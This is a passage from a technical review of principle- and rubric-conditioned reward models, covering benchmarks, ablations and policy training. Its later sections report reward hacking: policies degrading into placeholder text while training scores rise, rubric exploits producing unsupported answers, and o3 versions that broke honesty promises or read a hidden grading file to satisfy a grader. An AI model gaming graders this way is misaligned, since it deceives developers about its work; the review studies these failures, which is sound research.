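Yu and colleagues most directly tested whether a reward model can apply standards it wasn't trained on. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, trained RewardAnything on 150 of them and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench. The training and test requests also come from different datasets.

For each test principle and request, ten language models wrote answers that tried to follow the principle. Four judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored every answer from 1 to 5 and ranked the answers. An algorithm then searched for the longest ranking in which at least three judges supported the order of every pair, leaving out answers whose place was in dispute. Two people checked each ranking, agreeing 89 percent of the time, and the researchers kept only the rankings both accepted.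 The benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs.

The researchers made about 4,000 training examples the same way, but without the human check. RewardAnything starts from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reads the principle, the request and all the answers, reasons about them, and outputs a score for each answer and a ranking. Training uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. Accuracy makes up 85 percent of the reward and correct formatting 15 percent. Larger mistakes lower the reward more. For example, if the correct scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers lowers it more than swapping the last two.

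The table shows accuracy on RABench's pairs, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |
| RewardAnything, 8B | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 80.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 72.8 |
| Best scalar reward model tested | 71.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted (RewardAnything's base model) | 71.3 |

Training on 150 principles improved the base model by 10.6 points on 50 others, which is good evidence that following principles is partly a general skill. But the two sets are fairly similar, because the same people wrote all 200 principles in one style and drew both sets from the same five categories. A test principle about tone, for example, probably resembles some of the training principles. A teacher's request for an explanation that "a seven-year-old could act out in class" is further from the training data than the test principles were.

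The labels are another limitation. The same four judges labelled the training and test data, so RewardAnything could score well by learning their shared preferences. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, which scored well on the test, also helped label it, but so did Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored much lower. The human checkers could reject a ranking but didn't produce their own, so they may have accepted plausible rankings that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

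### What the training contributed

Yu and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version of RewardAnything | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81.9 |
| No formatting reward | 78.5 |
| Credit only for exact matches | 78.2 |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 73.9 |
| Trained on pairs instead of whole lists | 73.2 |
| No principles in training or use | 67.4 |
| Supervised training instead of GRPO | 62.3 |

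The version without principles still gets 67.4 percent right, while a model that ignores the criterion gets 50 percent on Pitis and colleagues' reversal data. This is probably because every answer in RABench was an attempt to follow the principle, and stronger language models tend to make better attempts under any principle, so a reward model can order many of the pairs by general quality. Adding the principle raises accuracy by 14.5 points, which is a fairer measure of the description's contribution than comparing accuracy with chance.

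Supervised training left the model 9 points worse than its untrained base. The paper attributes this to memorising, but supervised training can work well for judge models, as Google's FLAMe shows. The cause may instead be that RewardAnything's training examples, as the paper describes them, contain scores and rankings but no worked reasoning. A model trained to copy them might stop reasoning before it scores.

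Results from another model support this reading. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) used supervised training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, keeping only examples where the reasoning led to the correct score. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.5 percent on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles, and 71.2 percent when trained without the reasoning.

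### How to word a new principle

RM-Bench's hard pairs set a correct, concise answer against an incorrect one that is longer and better formatted. Yu and colleagues used these pairs to test how RewardAnything responds to differently worded principles. One set of five principles ranged from "only length counts" to "only correctness counts". RewardAnything scored 82.5 percent when told to consider only correctness and 81.6 percent when told to use length only to break ties. It did notably worse when told to treat length and correctness as equally important.

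A model could follow the principle perfectly and still get that lower score. In a hard pair, one answer is correct and short while the other is wrong and long, so each meets one of two equally important goals. The principle includes no rule for choosing between them, so following it wouldn't necessarily lead to the answer that the benchmark counts as right.

A second set of principles varied in clarity. The vague one asked only for good responses, the next asked for accurate and detailed responses, and the last added rules for settling conflicts between those goals. The principle with rules gave the best results. The one that named both goals without rules sometimes did worse than the vague one, which the paper attributes to ambiguity. But in the hard pairs, the correct response is concise and the incorrect one is detailed. Asking for detail therefore favours the wrong response, while the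 structured principle states that a correct, concise response beats an incorrect, detailed one. This means the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

It does suggest that a task description should specify which goal takes priority when two conflict. For the photosynthesis pair, "Suitable for a young child and complete" doesn't determine which answer is better, but "Suitable for a young child; among suitable answers, prefer the more complete" favours the short one.

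RewardAnything scores 83.1 percent overall on RM-Bench, slightly below the 83.9 percent of a 32-billion-parameter generative model it was compared with. The paper reports 86.4 percent, the best in its comparison, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *RLBFF* that this figure averages individual examples, whereas the benchmark averages its four subject areas.

### Principles taken from people's comments

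Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to extract principles from people's written comments on answers. For each principle, the model recorded whether the answer satisfied it and quoted the supporting passage. The researchers kept a principle only if all three people who had commented on the answer raised a similar one. This left about 33,000 training examples with 1,414 different principles, many only one word long, such as "clarity".

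They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a principle. The reward is

$$r(d,x,y)=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid d,x,y)-\log p(\text{No}\mid d,x,y).$$

A 90 percent chance of "Yes" gives a score of about 2.2, and a 50 percent chance gives zero. The model generates only one token, so it can judge in less than a tenth of a second, while the generative judges in the comparison take more than ten seconds.

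For comparison, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model on the same requests and answers, and another yes-or-no model with helpfulness as its only principle. JudgeBench tests judgements of correctness. The researchers built PrincipleBench, which contains 487 pairs of answers. In each pair, exactly one answer satisfies the stated principle, and all three human annotators agreed.

| Model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
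|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no principle | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| One principle in training and use | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Many principles in training, one in use | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Many principles in training, one chosen per category in use | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |

The middle rows roughly compare a dedicated model with a conditioned one, though the two models judged by different principles. When restricted to "accuracy of information", the model trained on many principles was 2.0 points better than the single-principle model on one benchmark and 0.5 worse on the other. A developer with one standard may therefore lose little by training on many.

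The gains over the Bradley-Terry model are much smaller with an 8-billion-parameter base model, only 1.1 points on each of the first two benchmarks. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the researchers used the principle "ethical compliance", with which the large model scored 74.5 percent, compared with 69.4 percent for "accuracy of information". Ethics has little to do with whether a piece of reasoning is correct, so a description can evidently help for reasons other than its plain meaning. A developer who writes sensible descriptions for new tasks may therefore not get the same gain.

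PrincipleBench hardly tests this model on new standards, because clarity, accuracy, relevance and avoiding repetition are all in its training data. Scores on the benchmark also don't depend much on the description. The Bradley-Terry model isn't given the principle and still gets 89.5 percent right, since people usually prefer answers that are clear, accurate and complete. The model that is given the description scores 2.1 points higher, a difference of about ten pairs.

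The benchmark is more revealing about RewardAnything and R3, which scored 73.5 and 67.2 percent. Part of the shortfall comes from stricter scoring, because models that compare answers had to be right with the answers in both orders. On JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1 percent of the time when the better answer came first, 65.1 percent when it came second and 62.6 percent in both orders. But a generative model that Wang and colleagues trained to rate answers one at a time, so that order could not affect it, still scored below the Bradley-Terry model on PrincipleBench, at 83.8 percent. They suggest that reasoning models concentrate on correctness and neglect qualities such as clarity.

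### A new rubric for every request

R3 and OpenRubrics vary the descriptions further by giving the model a different rubric for each example. For R3, Anugraha and colleagues sampled 20,000 examples from 45 public datasets and filtered them to about 14,000. The rubrics depend on the task and the example, so no test rubric appeared in training. But the rubrics for comparisons and right-or-wrong judgements came from templates with three variants of the wording, so many of the test rubrics probably contain the same criteria as the training rubrics.

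Removing the rubrics lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 83.5 to 76.3 percent on RM-Bench and from 90.2 to 87.9 percent on RewardBench. The rubrics evidently help, but most of the correct verdicts don't require them. Every test example has its own rubric, so there is no comparison between familiar and unfamiliar rubrics.

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to write a rubric from the request and another to judge answers by it. To make the training rubrics, a language model compares a preferred answer with a rejected one and writes criteria that explain the difference. It then judges the pair using its own rubric, and the researchers discard rubrics that lead to the wrong choice. At test time, the rubric writer sees only the request.

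This training raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on a set of chat and instruction-following benchmarks from 57.7 to 70.1 percent. The best earlier reward model of similar size scored 61.7 percent. The largest gains were in judging whether an answer stays on topic (from 44.0 to 82.2 percent) and whether it follows precise instructions (from 8.1 to 34.4 percent). Yue and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model judged worse when it used its own rubrics, and these results suggest that training can fix much of that weakness.

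Still, Liu and colleagues tested whether the model can infer a suitable standard for a new request, not whether it follows a new standard that someone else supplies. Given only "Explain photosynthesis", the rubric writer could produce the teacher's standard or the examiner's only by luck.

### New kinds of rating task

The broadest test is in *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), which collects 5.3 million human judgements from earlier research into 102 training tasks, each with a hand-written definition and instructions. The tasks include choosing between two answers, rating one answer, sorting answers into categories and explaining a judgement. In one example, the task is to determine whether a news article supports every detail of a summary. The right answer is "No", because the summary describes a sculpture on a concrete plinth and the article doesn't mention a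 plinth.

The researchers trained FLAMe on these tasks, starting from a version of Google's 24-billion-parameter PaLM 2 that could already follow instructions. They evaluated it on 53 tasks from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which were held out of training. The table gives the scores in percent on those 11 benchmarks. The FLAMe-RM column gives the scores after another 50 steps of training on comparisons of answers.

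| Held-out benchmark | PaLM 2 | FLAMe | FLAMe-RM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of summaries | 13.3 | 48.0 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| Whether a document supports a claim | 54.8 | 81.1 | 80.8 | 80.6 |
| Text continuations (ContrSearch) | 46.0 | 69.9 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| RewardBench | 62.9 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 85.9 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless answers | 85.5 | 91.4 | 91.0 | 94.6 |
| Instruction following (AlpacaFarm) | 52.3 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 49.6 |
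| Literary translations | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Text continuations (RankGen) | 58.2 | 62.1 | 65.2 | 62.5 |
| Long answers to questions | 70.3 | 74.2 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Paraphrases | 48.3 | 48.3 | 47.8 | 45.0 |
| Poems | 54.2 | 53.6 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

FLAMe averages 67.3 percent on these benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for PaLM 2 and 65.6 for GPT-4. This is strong evidence that training on many described tasks also improves a judge on other tasks. But the gains are very uneven, and three of the four largest are on tasks closely similar to ones in the training data. That data included comparisons of summaries from the same dataset as the summary ratings, many fact-checking tasks, and comparisons of chat, code, mathematics and safety answers. FLAMe did not improve on poems and paraphrases, where taste matters more or the task is less familiar.

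Some of the improvement may also come from learning the required output format. PaLM 2 scored 45.2 percent on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which is below chance, and failing to follow the format could produce such a score. Every RewardBench category used the same instructions, so the gain there doesn't show that FLAMe can switch between standards.

R3's results are similarly uneven across kinds of rating. The next table compares its 8-billion-parameter version with the base model it was trained from and Prometheus 2, the 7-billion-parameter open judge. The last row is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

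| Test | Qwen3 8B | R3 8B | Prometheus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, comparing answers | 72.4 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| RewardBench, comparing answers | 82.7 | 88.8 | 71.6 |
| Science answers, right or wrong | 92.4 | 93.6 | 56.5 |
| Hard reasoning, right or wrong | 90.9 | 90.7 | 54.0 |
| Summaries, faithful or not | 72.5 | 65.8 | 60.7 |
| FeedbackBench, ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Prometheus 2 does best on FeedbackBench and worst everywhere else, so Anugraha and colleagues call it specialised. Its older base model probably explains some of its trouble with science and reasoning. R3 accepts every rating format and is far more versatile, but its training made the base model 6.7 points worse at spotting unfaithful summaries.

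### Describing first, specialising after

Further training can make a general judge better at a specific task. Vu and colleagues made FLAMe-RM by training FLAMe for 50 more steps on equal parts of four datasets about chat, reasoning and safety. At eight examples per step, this took only 400 examples, all from datasets already used to train FLAMe. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.0 to 87.8 percent.

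All of the net gain came from the hard chat pairs, where accuracy rose from 66.2 to 75.7 percent. Safety improved by 1.1 points, while ordinary chat fell by 2.5 and reasoning by 0.9. On the other ten held-out benchmarks, the average barely changed, from 65.4 to 65.1, but accuracy on one of the text-continuation tests dropped from 69.9 to 57.5. Those percentages match 79 and 65 correct answers out of 113, so this large drop comes from a small test.

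The researchers also tried specialising from the start. They measured how training on each task affected RewardBench scores, gave the helpful tasks more weight, and trained PaLM 2 on the new mixture for 5,000 steps. This model scored 87.0 percent on RewardBench using about one twenty-fifth as much data as FLAMe. Its average on the other ten benchmarks was 63.3, lower than both FLAMe and FLAMe-RM. General training followed by brief specialisation did slightly better on both measures, but needed much more training. The new mixture had an advantage on RewardBench because the researchers had used that benchmark to choose its weights.

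### Judging an agent's work

Judging an agent differs from judging an answer because the evidence can cover hundreds of steps and many files, and an error may not show up in the agent's own account. In one case from *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to classify voice recordings but used the wrong file path, so every clip loaded as silence. The agent labelled all 158,538 test clips "unknown" and reported no error. The judge found the fault by running code on the prediction file.

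AdaPRA uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge without changing its weights, and stores what it learns as text. The researchers collected five attempts at each of 38 fairly easy data science competitions. A language model compared the better attempts with the worse ones and wrote 17 rubrics based on the differences, such as one that calls for testing a stronger type of model before stopping. The researchers then used these rubrics, plus two about using repeated attempts, as the unchanged starting point for 54 harder competitions, including some with images, audio and molecules.

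For each rubric, the judge estimates how likely the agent is to have satisfied it and how relevant it is at that stage. The agent sees only relevant rubrics that it has probably failed. The judge can also add rubrics for a particular competition. In one about house prices, it added a check for predictions that were too close to the average.

With AdaPRA, an agent built on an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model rose by 24.5 percentile points on the easier competitions' leaderboards and by 14.8 on the harder ones. The system also keeps the agent's files between attempts, which accounted for 16.3 points of the gain on the easier competitions, while the judge accounted for the other 8.2. Naik and colleagues report that the rubrics also helped on the harder competitions and improved a second agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2. So written rubrics can transfer to harder tasks and to another model's mistakes,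 at least within data science and with a strong judge to apply them.

### How many labels does a dedicated model need to overtake a description?

A description works from the first example, while a dedicated model starts badly and improves as labels accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that the dedicated model's error with $n$ labels is $e_\infty + c/\sqrt{n}$, where $e_\infty$ is the error it would have with unlimited labels. If the described model's error is $e_d$, the dedicated model overtakes it at

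$$n^* = \left(\frac{c}{e_d-e_\infty}\right)^2.$$

Let $e_\infty$ be 15 percent and $c$ be 300 percentage points. The dedicated model needs 3,600 labels to match a description with an error of 20 percent. If better wording reduces that error to 17 percent, it needs 22,500. If the description's error is 15 percent or lower, the dedicated model never overtakes it. The number of labels needed therefore depends heavily on how well the description works, and it will vary across tasks.

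*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports the nearest direct measurement. A prompted judge with 24 billion parameters matched human labels on 70.0 percent of 590 test items. After full fine-tuning on 3,349 labels, it matched them on only 65.9 percent. The fine-tuning used a standard recipe with unadjusted settings, so better training might have reversed the result. Still, the result shows that training on 3,349 labels doesn't guarantee that a specialised model will outperform a prompted one.

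The same labels helped much more when the researchers left the judge unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the judge's internal signals as input. The probe has 41 parameters and reached 75.3 percent. Updating 23.6 billion weights with a few thousand labels can damage what the model has already learned, whereas a probe only has to learn how to extract it.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a probe on 500 human labels, used it to label a larger dataset, and trained language models on the result. Models trained directly on human labels overtook these once they had between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. That is a plausible order of magnitude for the number of labels a separate reward model would need to overtake a prompted one in an easy case, but the paper tested a probe instead of a task description, and it measured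 the trained language models, not the accuracy of a reward model.

Labels can also improve the task description. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) derives general rubrics from preference pairs, and its procedure found little new after 70 pairs, or 1.5 percent of the available data. Yue and colleagues used 100 labelled cases per field to choose instructions that raised a small judge's accuracy by 13.5 points. A developer with a few hundred labels should therefore compare a dedicated model with a description improved using the same labels, rather than with a first draft.

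## What happens when a language model is trained against the scores?

The accuracy figures so far come from answers collected in advance. In policy training, the language model learns to write the kinds of answers that score well, so a fault in the reward model that affects very few test pairs can end up affecting most of the policy's output.

Suppose the starting policy opens 1 in 1,000 of its explanations with "This is suitable for all ages", and the reward model wrongly gives any such answer a very high score. Only about 0.2 percent of test pairs contain the phrase, so the fault hardly lowers the measured accuracy. But if best-of-n sampling draws 1,000 answers, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the phrase, and that answer wins. Policy training goes further. Under the exact solution of the training objective, a lead of $10\tau$ in score multiplies an answer's odds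 by $e^{10}$:

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\times e^{10}\approx 22.$$

At odds of 22 to 1, 96 percent of answers now contain the phrase. As the policy changes, it also writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and a fixed test set can't measure the reward model's accuracy on them.

### Rising scores and worsening answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this process while training Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and science requests, each with its own rubric. A general model, GPT-4o mini, marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 steps, the researchers tested the policy on a separate benchmark, using both GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token.

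On the medical benchmark, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On the science benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

Consistent generosity in the training judge can't explain this pattern, because a constant error wouldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. A change in the stronger judge's errors could explain it, so the researchers also examined the answers. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline, since that reward averaged 98.0 percent on the medical requests over steps 400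 to 600. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work found the same rise and fall with learned reward models, so training a dedicated model doesn't avoid the problem.

### Training a policy on one written principle

Yu and colleagues tested whether a written principle can guide policy training without any new preference pairs. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 requests from a safety dataset, with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. The principle put safety first but discouraged refusing safe or harmlessly borderline requests. After safety, it gave equal weight to warmth, appropriate humour and real helpfulness, and ranked content and tone above presentation. It wasn't one of the 200 principles used in RewardAnything's training and benchmark.

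For comparison, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B in the same way with a Skywork reward model, a general scalar model that scored highest on the safety part of RM-Bench. They tested the policies on XSTest, which contains 250 safe requests that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe requests. To compare answer quality, they had GPT-4.1 judge pairs of the policies' answers to chat questions from MT-Bench.

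The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork-trained policy. It still refused most unsafe requests, but more of its refusals offered sympathy and an alternative. When a user asked how to slash an ex's tires, the Skywork-trained policy refused and listed the legal consequences. The RewardAnything-trained policy acknowledged the user's anger, explained the harm and suggested professional help. The original model had suggested talking to a friend or counselor, so in this case the training mainly changed the tone and doubled the length. On MT-Bench, GPT-4.1 clearly preferred the RewardAnything-trained policy's answers.

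On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the Skywork model is 96.0 percent accurate and RewardAnything is 90.2 percent accurate, yet the policy trained against the Skywork model did worse in this study. High accuracy under one standard didn't help much with another. The Skywork model was also a general reward model, not one trained for this principle. Choosing between the two designs would require comparing RewardAnything with a dedicated model trained on pairs labelled by the same principle, which the case study doesn't include.

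The MT-Bench result also calls for some caution, because GPT-4.1 helped label RewardAnything's training data and may share its preferences. The reward model also got some of its safety guidance from its standing instructions, which tell it not to endorse harmful content, rather than from the principle. The study compares only finished policies, so we can't tell whether their quality peaked earlier and then declined, as it did in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

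Other evidence suggests that conditioned reward models can train useful policies. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues used one of their principle-based reward models to train the larger Qwen3-32B, and the resulting policy was competitive with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. InternLM2's developers also used descriptions in PPO, but their ablation measured only the reward model's accuracy.

### Faults in the text and faults in the model

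Let $s$ be the score that a developer would want an answer to get, $s_d$ the score that the description literally calls for, and $r$ the score that the reward model gives. The error then has two parts:

$$r-s=(r-s_d)+(s_d-s).$$

A score can be wrong because the reward model misapplies the description or because the description leaves out something the developer meant. Suppose the description is "suits a young child". A reward model that gives high scores to any answer with exclamation marks is misapplying it. But even a model that applied it perfectly might give a high score to a charming story in which plants eat soil, because the description doesn't require accuracy. The better a reward model follows its description, the more such omissions matter.

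A bad description can mislead even a reward model that follows descriptions well. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is the longer one, RewardAnything's accuracy fell from 82.5 percent under "only correctness counts" to 20.5 percent under "only length counts". Less obvious flaws also matter. Accuracy was 75.0 percent with a vague request for good responses, but 65.8 percent with a request for accurate and detailed ones.

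A dedicated model has the same two kinds of error, but its standard exists only in the labels. In an example on Yu and colleagues' project page, one answer to a question about extinct bears correctly describes the cave bear and the short-faced bear at length, while the other briefly and wrongly names the woolly mammoth, the woolly rhinoceros and the thylacine. The preferred answer is both correct and longer, so a model trained on many such pairs can learn to reward length. In another pair, both answers recommend sensible alternatives to the Chrome browser, but the preferred one is a numbered list. A policy trained on the resulting scores would learn to write long lists, and the developer would have no written standard to correct.

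Conditioned models can learn these habits too, since they also train on examples, and a habit can affect the score more than the description does. Once someone notices the fault, a dedicated model needs new labels to correct it, whereas a developer can sometimes correct a conditioned model by editing its input. Sun and colleagues did this with SALMON by adding a sentence against self-praise to its principles.

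### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Language models now write many of the descriptions used in policy training. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such descriptions reward the wrong answer. Each of the benchmark's 169 tasks has a small packet of documents and a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support. An honest answer has to point this out. Each task also has a certificate, hidden from the description's writer, that lists which claims an answer may and may not make.

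In each test, a language model writes a rubric from the question and the documents. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 then uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checks its own answer against the certificate. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus 5's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

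One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and very uncertain evidence for hospital patients, and give no such probability. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave full marks on one criterion for the answer "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed a lack of effect. It also gave a refusal no points on two format criteria worth 30 points in total. The attacking answer gave 0.0% and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, so the error was in the rubric.

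The next table shows the percentage of rubrics exploited, for some of the eleven rubric writers and two reference rubrics. The stress set contains 45 tasks on which the attack had succeeded against at least two of three reference writers, so its rates are higher than usual by design.

| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | Stress set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 42 |
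| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 | 82 |
| Simple preference for decisive answers | – | 64 |
| Rubric based on the certificate | – | 0 |

Stronger models generally wrote rubrics that were harder to exploit, but even the best rubrics were exploited in 8 percent of the 150 tasks. Adding safety guidance to the rubric-writing prompt didn't eliminate the exploits. Certificate-based rubrics were never exploited, which shows that this judge could resist the attacks when the rubric covered them. However, that result is partly due to the setup, because the same certificates determined what counted as an exploit.

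The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the final check. Qin and colleagues tried three versions of the check on the same 45 rubrics from one writer, with the same attacking answers and scores, and found that 33.3, 75.6 and 66.7 percent of the rubrics were exploited. The attacker could also read the rubric, which a policy usually cannot do. A policy that receives only scores would have to find the same answers by trial and error. The benchmark therefore shows that these exploits exist, but it doesn't measure how quickly policy training would find them.

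Rubrics can also fail when the judge writes them after seeing the answers. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (2026) calls this "principle drift". The criteria shift to suit the answer, and the policy learns to exploit this with flashy or evasive answers. The paper instead has the judge write its criteria from the request alone and then keep them fixed, and it reports more stable training and better answers in creative writing, safety and reasoning. But fixing the criteria early doesn't make them complete. The rubrics in *ImpossibleRubrics* were also written before the answers, and Yue and colleagues found that rubrics written from the request alone often lacked an important criterion.

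### Changing the rubric during training

Yang and colleagues' remedy leaves the text alone and changes which parts of it count. At each training step, their method drops a random share $f$ of a rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three. With $s_k$ equal to 1 if an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ for the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k},$$

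where $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out. All 16 attempts at a request face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, which means the method adds no judging cost.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 4 points on a single criterion, such as "well organised", and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. With independent dropout at $f=0.5$, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as a proven explanation of their results.

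The table shows the stronger judge's scores in percent. The first column of figures shows the best score that training reached without dropout, and the other columns show averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and benchmark | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30 percent dropped | Late, 50 percent dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
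| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the 8-billion-parameter policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak on science by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. A developer who could occasionally test the policy with a stronger judge would have done better to stop training near the peak.

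The researchers also ran most settings only once. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, which they trained twice with 50 percent dropout. Its late average was 26.2 percent in the first run and 23.1 percent in the second, which is no better than the 23.2 percent reached without dropout. Random variation between runs could therefore explain all the medical gains. The 7-point gain on science at 8 billion parameters is more convincing.

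Dropping a criterion has little effect if another one rewards the same thing. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation, dropping each independently with 50 percent probability removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time ($0.5^3$). Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together, which would remove all three half the time. Late scores rose by another 0.8 to 2.8 points over independent dropout, but the 2.8 comes from the second pair of runs on the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In the first pair, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

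Too much dropout can lower performance. On the medical benchmark, dropping 60 percent of the criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's late average to 27.7, slightly below its average without dropout. The opposite approach, giving extra weight to the criteria on which the attempts differed most, lowered it to 27.0.

The method drops criteria from a rubric, so it needs a rubric with many of them. Rubrics in the training data had about 30 on average. The method doesn't work with a one-sentence principle or a dedicated scalar model, because neither has a list of criteria to drop from. The usual remedies for learned reward models are to combine several models' scores or average their weights, and both require training extra models.

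### Policies that follow the grader

In the examples so far, a policy could find a fault by chance and repeat whatever earned a reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a more direct route, in which the model acts on what it has learned about its grader. They call this reward-seeking. A grader here is any process that scores the model's output, including a reward model.

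Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader acts like one that follows its developers whenever the grader and the developers agree. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents didn't describe how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. A change in a copy's behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference was evidence of reward-seeking.

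The two parties' preferences had to conflict. In early trials with only one party's preference, models often inferred that the others shared it. A model that learned the grader liked a certain coding style could then adopt that style to please users.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time after documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time after documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests with neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against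 users or developers. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other.

The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and these versions of o3 aren't the released model. The grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a reward model with a written description. But if the result also holds for such reward models, any gap between a description and what its writer meant would do more harm.

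Suppose a rubric gives marks for specific numbers but doesn't require evidence for them. A policy that responds only to past rewards has to produce an unsupported number before training can reinforce that behavior. A reward-seeking policy that has inferred the rule could invent numbers in subjects that training never covered. Further training against invented numbers might then only teach the policy where the grader checks for them. Højmark and colleagues raise this concern about alignment training in general.

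Written descriptions are also vulnerable because a policy may be able to read them. One o3 version added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file in its workspace checked for it. A rubric stored in the same place would be just as easy to read, while a standard inside a dedicated model's weights is much harder to read. Developers who use descriptions to train agents should store them where the agents can't access them.

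### One shared fault or several separate ones

If one conditioned reward model scores ten tasks, a fault such as a bias toward tidy summaries can raise scores on all of them and reinforce the same wrong behavior in the policy on every task. Yang and colleagues describe a small version of this problem, in which generic criteria such as "well-organized" appear in many rubrics, so a template that satisfies one is rewarded across many requests. With dedicated models, the fault might affect only one task, but each model has less training data and may have more faults.

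Suppose the shared model has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault that affects all ten tasks, and each dedicated model has an independent 20 percent chance of one that affects its own task. On average, faults then affect one task with the shared model and two with the dedicated models. But the chance that faults affect all ten tasks is 10 percent with the shared model and about 1 in 10 million with the dedicated models. On the other hand, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one dedicated model has a fault, and the developer has to find each one separately. Despite their higher average, the dedicated models are better if failure on every task would be much worse than failure on a few.

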